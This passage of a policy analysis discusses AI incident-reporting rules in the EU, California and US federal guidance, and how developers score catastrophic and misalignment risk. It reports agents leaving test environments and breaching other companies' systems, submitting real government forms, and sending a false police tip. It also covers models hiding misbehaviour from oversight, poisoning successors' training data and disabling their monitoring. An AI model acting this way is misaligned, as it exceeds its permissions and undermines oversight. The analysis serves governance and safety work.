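OpenAI notified the AI Office. The Code treats a serious cyberattack as a reportable incident, so it fairly clearly covers the breach. The Act covers it less clearly, because it has no separate category for hacking and the provider must show or suspect one of the listed harms. Article 73 would not apply, because an agent in a laboratory test is not a high-risk system of the kind it covers.

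*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Under the Act's wording, if an agent left its test environment, read another company's files and changed nothing, the developer could argue that there was no serious harm to property, even though its controls had failed just as badly as they did in July. Whether a developer has to report could then depend on what the agent happened to find after it escaped. The research exemption could exclude other cases, particularly if the model has never been on the market.

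A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about an incident known as "RubyGems" (also the name of a software repository for the Ruby programming language), according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented this as a failure to follow EU rules, but also wrote that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Nobody outside the company and the Commission has enough information to tell whether OpenAI broke the rule or the incident fell below the threshold.

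The newest American definition would cover the Hugging Face breach most easily. It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published in October. "Super intelligence," or SI, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls their operator imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The definition applies whether or not the agents affect anyone outside the company. Leaving a test environment qualifies if nobody told the models to do it.

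Under this definition, an action does not count as uninstructed if an adversary directed it. For example, if an agent obeys a malicious instruction that a criminal hid in a web page, the agencies do not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction helps people learn from the reports, because a remedy for hidden instructions may not stop an agent that leaves its assigned task unprompted.

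The NSA describes control incidents differently in its press release on the guidance, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent disabled its own monitoring and engineers stopped it a minute later, the event would meet the definition in the guidance but perhaps not the one in the press release. The discrepancy has no legal effect because the guidance is voluntary, but it would matter if officials based a mandatory rule on either version.

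### What became public without a mandatory report

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says the public learned about most of the year's incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI developers, government evaluators and companies that agents had breached. Besides the Hugging Face case, it mentions agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

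OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. Publishing them was useful, but OpenAI chose which cases to include and how much to write about each. Readers cannot tell whether these 19 cases are most of the total or a small part of it.

Anthropic made its own disclosures in October. It had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip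 about a homicide to the Philadelphia police.

Neither event would likely count as a critical safety incident in California, since nobody was hurt and neither model appears to have deceived Anthropic. But both show how long an incident can go unnoticed. The model sent the false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticized the company for taking roughly two months to detect and report it.

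Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so its deadline would not have shortened that part of the delay. A developer with poor monitoring may discover an incident months late and still file on time. The law therefore gives developers little reason to improve their monitoring.

The length of the deadline matters more after discovery. Anthropic found the visa applications in late September and told the State Department on October 8, at least eight days later. That would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline but possibly met California's 15-day deadline, had either law applied. Neither law would have guaranteed that the affected agency was told, because both require reports to the state government.

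The delay was longer in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, in June 2026, but the government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable." During those three months, officials could not investigate the breach or, if necessary, warn the people whose data the portal held.

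Voluntary disclosure has given the public more detail about individual incidents than the mandatory channels have, but it is unreliable because each company decides what to publish and can stop at any time. It works best when someone outside the company already knows about the incident, as Hugging Face did.

### Near misses and GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent experts investigate them, or that other companies learn from them. Even in Europe, where OpenAI did notify the authorities, the rules did not require an independent investigation or oblige OpenAI to share its lessons with other developers. OpenAI and others did investigate the Hugging Face breach voluntarily, and Kara credits those investigations with concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important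 questions open. The brief makes seven recommendations:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
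- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

Reliable attribution, preserved logs and follow-up checks would make an incident easier to trace. If a company found that an unknown AI agent had copied files from its server, attribution would identify the agent's developer. The logs would show what instructions the agent had and which model version it ran on. Without them, even a developer willing to help might not be able to explain what happened. A follow-up check would show whether the developer had fixed the problem.

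The proposal to include training and evaluation explicitly would accomplish more in the EU, where the main uncertainty is the research exemption, than in California. California already accepts that an incident can occur during internal use, since its form includes a question about this. However, its injury requirement would still exclude most laboratory incidents, wherever they occurred.

The near-miss proposal is the most ambitious, because there are probably many more near misses than incidents. An injury may depend on bad luck as well as bad controls, so a regulator who sees only injuries learns about few failures and learns about them late. Hoefer argues that near misses can show "what nearly fails repeatedly." If ten agents at four companies got past the same kind of network filter without causing harm, near-miss reports would let officials warn everyone who used it. None of those events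 would reach Cal OES under the current definition.

But there may be too many near misses for officials to read. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agent tests a week, and its safeguards block a forbidden action in 1% of them. Reporting each one would mean 200 reports a week from a single company. If the law treated them like critical safety incidents, Cal OES would have to review them all and could easily miss a serious warning.

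A near miss is also hard to define. The federal guidance defines it as an event that did not become a control incident "but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so." If an agent tries three times to reach a blocked website and the filter stops it each time, one company might record a near miss because the agent tried to leave its task, while another might record nothing because the control worked as intended. The company with the stricter interpretation would then look more dangerous.

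Liability may be the most difficult objection, because better reports expose the company to more of it. Hoefer points out that a candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. This would help other developers avoid the same failure, but it would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew. The company's lawyers would have good reason to keep the report as short as the rules allow, and California's form allows a very short one.

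A safe harbor could reduce that pressure, but it needs limits. If reporting an incident protected a developer from all consequences, the developer could run an agent with no restrictions and escape responsibility by promptly reporting the damage. A narrower version might prevent officials from using the report itself as evidence of fault while leaving them free to prove the same facts from server logs or witnesses. The Commission's assurance that filing is not an admission of wrongdoing is weaker still, since it does not stop anyone from using the report's contents. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which seems right when nobody knows how much protection would make companies candid.

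The other two objections are easier to meet if regulators set different reporting rules for different kinds of events. Developers could be required to report promptly each case in which an agent reaches an outside party's systems, even if no one is hurt. They could report blocked attempts as counts by type and describe only the most serious in full. California already receives summaries of internal-use risk, usually every quarter, and could collect the counts in the same filing. This approach would need a common severity scale, which the federal agencies list as an area for future work.

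Near misses might also be better handled through information sharing than through formal reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* observes that existing proposals differ, and sometimes conflict, in their designs and policy goals. A system built for learning should make it easy and safe to report minor failures, while one built to hold companies responsible needs names, evidence and deadlines. A government that wants both may need two channels, and it would have to decide in advance which events belong in each so that companies don't have to choose under pressure.

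### OpenAI's proposal for California

A month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said California's SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It suggested requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthening cybersecurity throughout a model's development (Sizov, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*).

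This was a change of position. Kim (2026), in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*, recalls that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and that its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom in August 2025 not to adopt AI rules that could drive startups out of the state. The company now supports what it calls "reverse federalism," in which states adopt compatible protections that could form the basis of a national standard.

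The monitoring proposal would require developers to watch their models during tests, so they would discover more incidents and the reporting period would start sooner. According to Kim, the proposal covers models that bypass security controls and leak a third party's confidential information, which is close to what happened in July.

But monitoring alone would not bring such an incident to the state's attention. A developer could detect and contain an escape within minutes and have no duty to report it, because nobody was injured. California would also need to change the definition of a critical safety incident. The simplest amendment would restore the duty to report stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is injured, perhaps with a minimum severity to exclude trivial cases.

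An independent reviewer of the kind proposed in the recommendations that Newsom's office announced might find incidents that a developer had missed. But those findings would have to go into an incident report only under the same broader definition.

### The federal process

The federal government relied mainly on voluntary arrangements until Anthropic's disclosures. On October 9, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said in a statement published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force also expects companies to cooperate with law enforcement and to work with the owners of affected systems to keep incidents from happening again.

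This may not be a legal mandate. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not specify a penalty or an enforcement mechanism. It also left "incident" undefined. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with leading developers, which President Trump has called "morally binding." *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15.

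Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a vice chair of the task force, was assigned at the meeting to build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on AI risks, covering "model control and accountability," cybersecurity and biosecurity.

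The government can also press companies to report without a statute. Emil Michael of the Pentagon has said he would use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Such threats may well produce reports faster than a statute would. But a company that cannot predict how officials will react, or even which events they want to hear about, may report every minor fault or have its lawyers study each case before it reports anything. A published definition of what must be reported and a known penalty for failing to report it would be better for both companies and the government.

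The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after the meeting is closer to a working system, although it is voluntary. Its ten practices run from preparation to reporting. Under the guidance, developers should limit what agents can access, test their monitoring, keep evidence, and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. They should then coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports.

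A developer that did all this would have the evidence to trace an incident from the agent's first unauthorized action to the repair. California's form could give officials only a date and a paragraph. The federal guidance also covers near misses and has channels for sharing information about them, so it already includes much of GovAI's first proposal, though following it is voluntary.

More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on incident management in May. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin from November, lists the agency's next steps, which include updating its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying which responsibilities fall to a model's developer, the company that deploys it and its users. The division of responsibilities will matter more as agents work in other companies' systems. If a bank's employee gives an agent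 too much access and it makes unauthorized payments, the bank will probably notice first, but the developer may be the only one able to explain why the agent made them.

The federal process could also change what California receives. Cal OES may accept a federal standard in place of the state's own reporting rules, and that standard can be a guidance document, so voluntary federal practices could in principle qualify. A developer that chose to follow them would then have to comply, because failing to meet the designated standard would violate California law.

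The designated standard does not have to require reports to California. A developer could therefore notify only the federal government, and Cal OES might learn about an incident only if federal officials passed the information on. The state would gain a stricter standard but could lose its own record of incidents.

### What the annual summaries will leave out

Starting in 2027, Cal OES will send California's Legislature and Governor an annual summary of critical safety incidents. It must anonymize and aggregate the information, and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

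The first report may state that Cal OES reviewed no critical safety incidents in 2026. A reader who remembers the Hugging Face breach might suspect that OpenAI had concealed it, when in fact officials had decided that it did not qualify. A zero could also mean that developers had failed to discover or report incidents that did qualify. Readers could not tell from the number alone which explanation was correct.

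A small number would not be much easier to interpret. If Cal OES reported three incidents, nobody could match them with OpenAI's 19 published cases or Anthropic's disclosures, so a journalist could not check whether a company had given the state and the public the same account.

Anonymity is also difficult when only a few companies build frontier models. A well-informed reader might guess the company from a sentence such as "a model used internally deceived its developer's monitoring system in June." To avoid that, Cal OES may have to describe incidents so generally that other developers learn little from them. Aggregation works less well when there are only a few unusual incidents than when there are thousands of similar ones, as with car accidents.

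The figures would become even less reliable if developers reported incidents through a federal channel instead of to Cal OES. The summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so the count could fall while the number of incidents rose. Cal OES would need to disclose how many developers had switched before anyone could compare one year with the next.

Cal OES could still publish useful information in anonymized form, including the number of incidents in each legal category, the number of reports it judged to be below the threshold, and the number of developers that told it about a corrective action. It could also publish the typical time from incident to discovery and from discovery to report, which would show whether monitoring was improving. SB 53 specifies what the reporting form must include but does not bar Cal OES from adding to it, so the office could begin by adding a field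 for the date of discovery.

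## Turning risk assessments into levels and scores

Frontier developers condense hundreds of pages of tests and arguments into a word or two, such as "Critical" for a capability or "low" for a risk. These labels usually come from an ordinal scale, which puts items in order but does not show how far apart they are. A "low" risk is worse than a "very low" one, but it could be twice as bad or a hundred times as bad.

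### How a judgment becomes a level

To assign a level, a developer defines a harm, chooses indicators that would show whether a model could cause it, sets a cut-off, and decides which side of the cut-off the model is on. Any of these choices can change the level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines in detail the harm covered by its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with new biological or chemical weapons. The weapon must have the potential to cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, but without the model it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

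Anthropic suggests measuring how much the model helps compared with a world where the best AI dates from 2023. Each new model may add only a little to the one before, so a developer that measured only the latest addition might never reach the threshold, however much help its models gave in total.

The cut-off for CB-2 is much less exact. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because they might miss new dangers or give a warning too early. It began requiring an argument that the model was far enough from the threshold. This lets staff consider all the evidence, but outsiders have no number to check.

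Anthropic does put numbers on its threshold for automated AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider it met if the rate of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic judges the doubling against the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

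In Anthropic's example, developers normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two of those years into one, so the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81, rather than 18. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which may speed up overall progress by much less because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for their experiments to run.

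Even with these numbers, Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." In July 2026 the company clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools kept it steady, the tools would have doubled the rate without meeting the threshold. Steady progress is weaker evidence of the self-reinforcing progress that Anthropic wants to detect.

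Company insiders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards.

### One threshold, two answers

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met its automated-research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, it told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers a single model and the prospectus covers where the company expects its research to go.

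The policy allows both answers, since it refers to progress that Anthropic can "observe or expect." But the difference could affect whether the company needs an outside review. Anthropic must get one for any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, it is unclear whether its next report would need the review.

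The evaluator METR had trouble placing earlier models too, even with extensive access to non-public data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Two organizations can therefore agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about its level.

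Anthropic had described the difficulty in February, when it said it had to rely on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold.

The level a company assigns also depends on its standard of proof, so two companies with the same threshold and the same evidence could assign different levels. A company that acts when it cannot rule out a danger will add safeguards earlier than one that waits for proof. OpenAI, for example, decided that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra weeks before it confirmed the rating.

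### Whether "High" means the same thing at another company

OpenAI uses two capability levels, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defined in April 2025. A High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways." OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Anthropic has four thresholds in version 3.4 of its policy, which it still listed as the latest version on December 2.

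| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Do the levels match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | CB-1 for known weapons; CB-2 for new ones | Roughly |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | No threshold in its scaling policy | No |
| Automated AI research | High, for a model as useful as giving every researcher a skilled assistant; Critical above that | One threshold, for replacing all research staff or doubling progress | High is easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold |
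| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Related capabilities under study, without High or Critical levels | One threshold, for widely trusted models that could plausibly carry it out | No |
| Manipulation | Handled outside the framework | Tiers in its system cards | No |

The levels match best for weapons. A model that helps someone with basic training make a known weapon amplifies an existing pathway, and one that makes new weapons possible could open a new pathway. The match is still approximate, because a model might help experts with known weapons without being much use to a beginner.

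For automated research, OpenAI defines its High level by how much help each researcher gets, while Anthropic defines its level by how fast AI improves overall. Every researcher could have an excellent assistant and progress could still speed up by only 30% if computing power remained scarce. Google DeepMind's threshold is no easier to compare, because the company removed the figure that illustrated what it meant by "substantial" acceleration. It also calls its thresholds "critical capability levels," which a reader could easily confuse with OpenAI's highest level, Critical.

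Even within OpenAI's framework, a High rating triggers different requirements depending on the risk area. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, lists the differences. In biology, a High rating requires security controls and, for outside release, safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, it probably also requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. In AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

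The EU Code has not produced a common scale either, because each signatory defines its own risk tiers. Soder and Prović explain that a company must compare the risks it finds with thresholds it set beforehand, then decide whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop. The AI Office can check whether a company followed its own tiers, but a model in one company's second tier may be more or less dangerous than a model in another company's second tier.

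### Capability levels and risk levels

OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "low" can describe the same model without the companies disagreeing, because OpenAI's levels measure what a model could do, while the ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports measure the risk that remains after safeguards. For example, a hypothetical model might be able to help a beginner make a known pathogen, but its developer's filters block nearly every request for such help. Its biological capability would be High on OpenAI's scale, and the remaining risk might be low on Anthropic's.

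The accuracy of a remaining-risk rating depends on how well the developer knows the state of its safeguards. Switching off a filter doesn't change a model's capability level, but it can make the risk rating wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August on a filtering gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report during that period.

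Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk also show that a category can be wide enough for a risk to grow without its rating changing. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By April, it was calling the risk "very low, but higher" than before.

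These ratings have no published numerical meaning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic as explaining that the phrase meant the models did not pose "a significant risk" of actions contributing "significantly" to a later catastrophe. One reader might take that to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance, and another a one-in-a-million chance.

The rise to "low" first appeared in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to a summary on the investment platform Webull, the company said its arguments would probably still support "very low," but it chose the higher rating because the recent incidents had made it less certain. That was a sensible precaution, but it means the rating combines an estimate of the risk with the company's confidence in that estimate. Readers who saw only the new rating might think Anthropic's models had become more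 dangerous, when the main change was that Anthropic trusted its own evidence less.

A rating can also be correct even if the argument for it is poor. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. That finding alone does not show that the risk was higher.

### Multiplying words

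Anthropic's August report breaks misalignment risk into parts rather than giving only a single rating. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post, explains that Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic then separates three types of misalignment: the kind it has already observed, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

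For each type, Anthropic considers roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Multiplying the three gives the risk from that type, and the total is the sum across types. Anthropic adds terms for pathways it has not thought of and for misalignment that someone creates deliberately.

Most of these factors are hard to turn into numbers because Anthropic rates them in words. For misalignment it has already observed, it rates the likelihood as high, the harm as low and the chance that safeguards fail as low. "High" could mean 0.9 and "low" 0.1, which makes the product 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.009. But "low" could also mean 0.01, which makes the product 0.00009, a hundred times smaller.

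It is also hard to judge how strongly several arguments together support a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that unknown, severe misalignment of the broad kind is "very unlikely." Of its four supporting arguments, two point to "unlikely" and two only to "somewhat unlikely." Weaker arguments can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. For example, if two tests each miss a fault 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if they always miss the same faults, the second test adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%.

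Some of Anthropic's arguments share the assumption that its models are unlikely to be able to hide misbehavior from the company's oversight. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the most important claim in the analysis. Anthropic has not seen such misalignment in earlier models, but that is reassuring only if the company would have noticed it. If the assumption is wrong, several of the low ratings are wrong at once, and multiplying them would make the total risk look much lower than it is.

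The post also criticizes the case for ignoring other pathways, which it says rests only on Anthropic having tried its best to think of them. Still, the breakdown is better than a one-word rating because a critic can say which factor seems too low and why.

### Likelihood times severity

A risk matrix is a more common way to combine ratings. An analyst ranks each risk by likelihood and by severity, then multiplies the two ranks to get a score. These scores can put two risks in the opposite order from their expected losses, even though expected loss is calculated in a similar way, by multiplying the probability of an event by the loss it would cause.

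For example, a matrix might have three ranks each for probability and loss. Both scales run from 0 to 1, where a loss of 1 is the worst under consideration. Values up to one third get rank 1, those above one third and up to two thirds get rank 2, and higher values get rank 3.

| | Probability | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.34 (rank 2) | 0.34 (rank 2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.34 × 0.34 = 0.12 |
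| Risk B | 0.32 (rank 1) | 0.99 (rank 3) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.32 × 0.99 = 0.32 |

Risk A has the higher score, so a company working down the list would deal with it first, even though the expected loss from risk B is about 2.7 times larger. The two probabilities are almost the same, but they get different ranks because the boundary between ranks falls between them. Risk A's loss of 0.34 gets the same rank as a loss of 0.66.

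In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that it does worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. This pattern is common among disasters, and probably among AI risks too. For example, a chatbot gives somebody bad advice every day, while a model helping to cause a pandemic would be very rare.

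Catastrophic risks are also hard to score because the highest severity rank usually has no upper limit. If that rank starts at 50 deaths, an accident that kills 60 people and a pandemic that kills 6 million would both receive it. If the two were equally likely, they would have the same score, even though the pandemic's expected loss is 100,000 times larger.

Wider bands can help if each one covers a factor of ten, such as 10 to 100 deaths and 100 to 1,000. The analyst should then add the likelihood and severity ranks, because adding powers of ten is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Two risks with the same total could still differ in expected loss by a factor of almost 100. If one total is at least two points higher than another, that risk has the larger expected loss, but a smaller difference doesn't reliably show which is larger.

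OpenAI and Anthropic define their capability thresholds in words rather than calculating them from a matrix, so Cox's criticism applies more directly to anyone who turns those levels into numbers. Scoring High as 2 and Critical as 3, then averaging across biology and cybersecurity, would assume that the steps between levels are equal and that a level in one field is as bad as the same level in another.

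### Putting numbers on the risk

When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk" across its models, but it still gives its overall ratings in words rather than numbers. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In a foreword to the report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), an international review of AI safety, India's technology minister wrote that risk management frameworks have "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps."

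A quantitative risk model starts with one route to harm and estimates each step in numbers. For example, criminals might use Alder 3 to break into hospital networks. Experts first estimate the risk without Alder 3. They might expect 20 serious attempts a year, a 5% chance that each succeeds, and $40 million in damage from each success. The expected loss is 20 × 0.05 × $40 million, or $40 million a year.

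The experts then see that Alder 3 completes 70% of its developer's network-intrusion tests. Real attacks could succeed less often, because a real hospital may have staff who notice an intruder and respond. The experts might raise their estimate from 5% to 10%, with a plausible range of 6% to 25%.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss per year | Increase due to Alder 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (without Alder 3) | $40 million | None |
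| 6% (low estimate) | $48 million | $8 million |
| 10% (central estimate) | $80 million | $40 million |
| 25% (high estimate) | $200 million | $160 million |

The high estimate of the increase is 20 times the low one, even though the table treats the number of attempts and the damage as certain. In practice, analysts also give ranges for those two quantities. They can run thousands of simulations, drawing a value for each quantity every time, and report the range that contains 90% of the results.

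Unlike a word, a numerical estimate lets other people test the assumptions behind it. If a hospital security officer thinks the central estimate should be 15%, she can recalculate the increase as $80 million, twice the original figure. She can also calculate how much a safeguard would be worth if it stopped half the attempts.

The main objection is that there is very little data on catastrophic harm. Analysts can check a model of hospital break-ins against past attacks, but they have no comparable record for an engineered pandemic. Suppose four years of widespread AI use have passed without a catastrophe. If catastrophes happened at random, at an average rate of three every four years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Four years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out even a very high rate with much confidence, and they are even weaker evidence about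 new models that can do far more than the old ones.

Assessors then have to rely mostly on expert opinion. Asking more experts reduces the effect of one person's mistake, but it does not help if they have all overlooked the same danger. Test results have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

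These are good reasons to distrust a single figure for the chance of catastrophe, but weaker reasons to prefer words. Someone who calls a risk "low" has the same gaps in the evidence but does not have to show them. A range as wide as one in 100 to one in 100,000 accurately shows officials how little anyone knows. For now, numerical models are probably most useful for comparing safeguards and for estimating harms such as fraud and hacking, where there are enough past cases to check the estimates.

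### Why coarse levels can still be useful

The best argument for coarse levels is that developers mainly need them to make decisions. OpenAI says that High and Critical each "map to specific operational commitments." If a company can respond in only two ways, by adding stronger safeguards before release or by adding them during development as well, it needs only two thresholds. A ten-point scale would create more disagreements over the rating without changing what the company does.

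With Astra, for example, OpenAI did not need to calculate the probability of a disastrous cyberattack before it tightened its monitoring, which required about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Waiting for a precise estimate would have left the model running with weaker safeguards.

But a level works well as a trigger only if the company has already decided how to respond. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to the Critical level. When Astra approached that level 16 months later, staff knew they needed stronger safeguards during development but still had to work out which ones.

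Anthropic has deliberately left some of its responses open. It found that listing specific controls for future capabilities was too rigid, so it now describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says developers of models that reach CB-2 will probably need security close to SL4, a demanding standard from the research organization RAND. Its own commitment at that threshold is to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. This is less than it thinks the industry needs, a gap it attributes to the need for collective action.

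A company also has a reason to avoid the higher level when that level requires a costly response. If a Critical rating adds 20% to computing costs, managers may prefer to read ambiguous results as High. A clear cut-off limits that temptation, as does a rule that the company must act when it cannot rule out the higher level.

None of this requires levels to be comparable between companies. A developer can use High to decide when to add a filter even if no other company defines it the same way. Using these levels to rank companies is a mistake, because a company with stricter definitions would report more High ratings and look more dangerous than a careless competitor. Outsiders who want to grade developers need a separate measure that applies the same test to all of them.

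Developers could make their risk levels much more informative with little extra work by publishing the cut-off, the standard of proof and their confidence alongside each one. In August, Anthropic could then have kept its misalignment rating at "very low" and lowered its confidence from, say, high to moderate. It could still have responded as cautiously as it would to a "low" rating, and readers would have known that its lower confidence was the reason.

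## Reporting and scoring effects on society

Thresholds such as Critical and CB-2 concern disasters that a model might cause. Societal impact is a broader term for how AI affects people in ordinary use, even when it works as intended. For example, a hiring tool may rank women below equally qualified men, a chatbot may give voters false information, and a benefits agency may use software to deny a claim without explaining why. A company may replace its translators with AI, and data centers use electricity and water.

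### Which laws ask about societal impact

The American frontier laws focus on catastrophic risk and mostly leave out other effects on society. None of the eleven items in a California transparency report concerns discrimination, jobs or the environment. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but the requirement applies to employers that use the tools, not to the company that trained the underlying model.

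European law covers more, including manipulation, fundamental rights and, in the Model Documentation Form, the energy a model uses. The form is not entirely clear about how to measure energy. The AI Office covered the subject in frequently asked questions drawn from webinars and submissions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026).

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They require public bodies and certain companies to assess how such a system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls on the organization that uses the system because the same software can do very different harm in a bank and in a welfare office. According to the European Commission, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August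 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until the rules apply, a city that starts using AI to decide who gets housing benefits has no duty under the AI Act to write such an assessment.

For most models, then, the public depends on what developers choose to report about societal impact and on what outsiders can find out for themselves.

### What developers and outsiders report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information exists. They collected the reports developers published with 186 models, along with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They scored each report and source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects.

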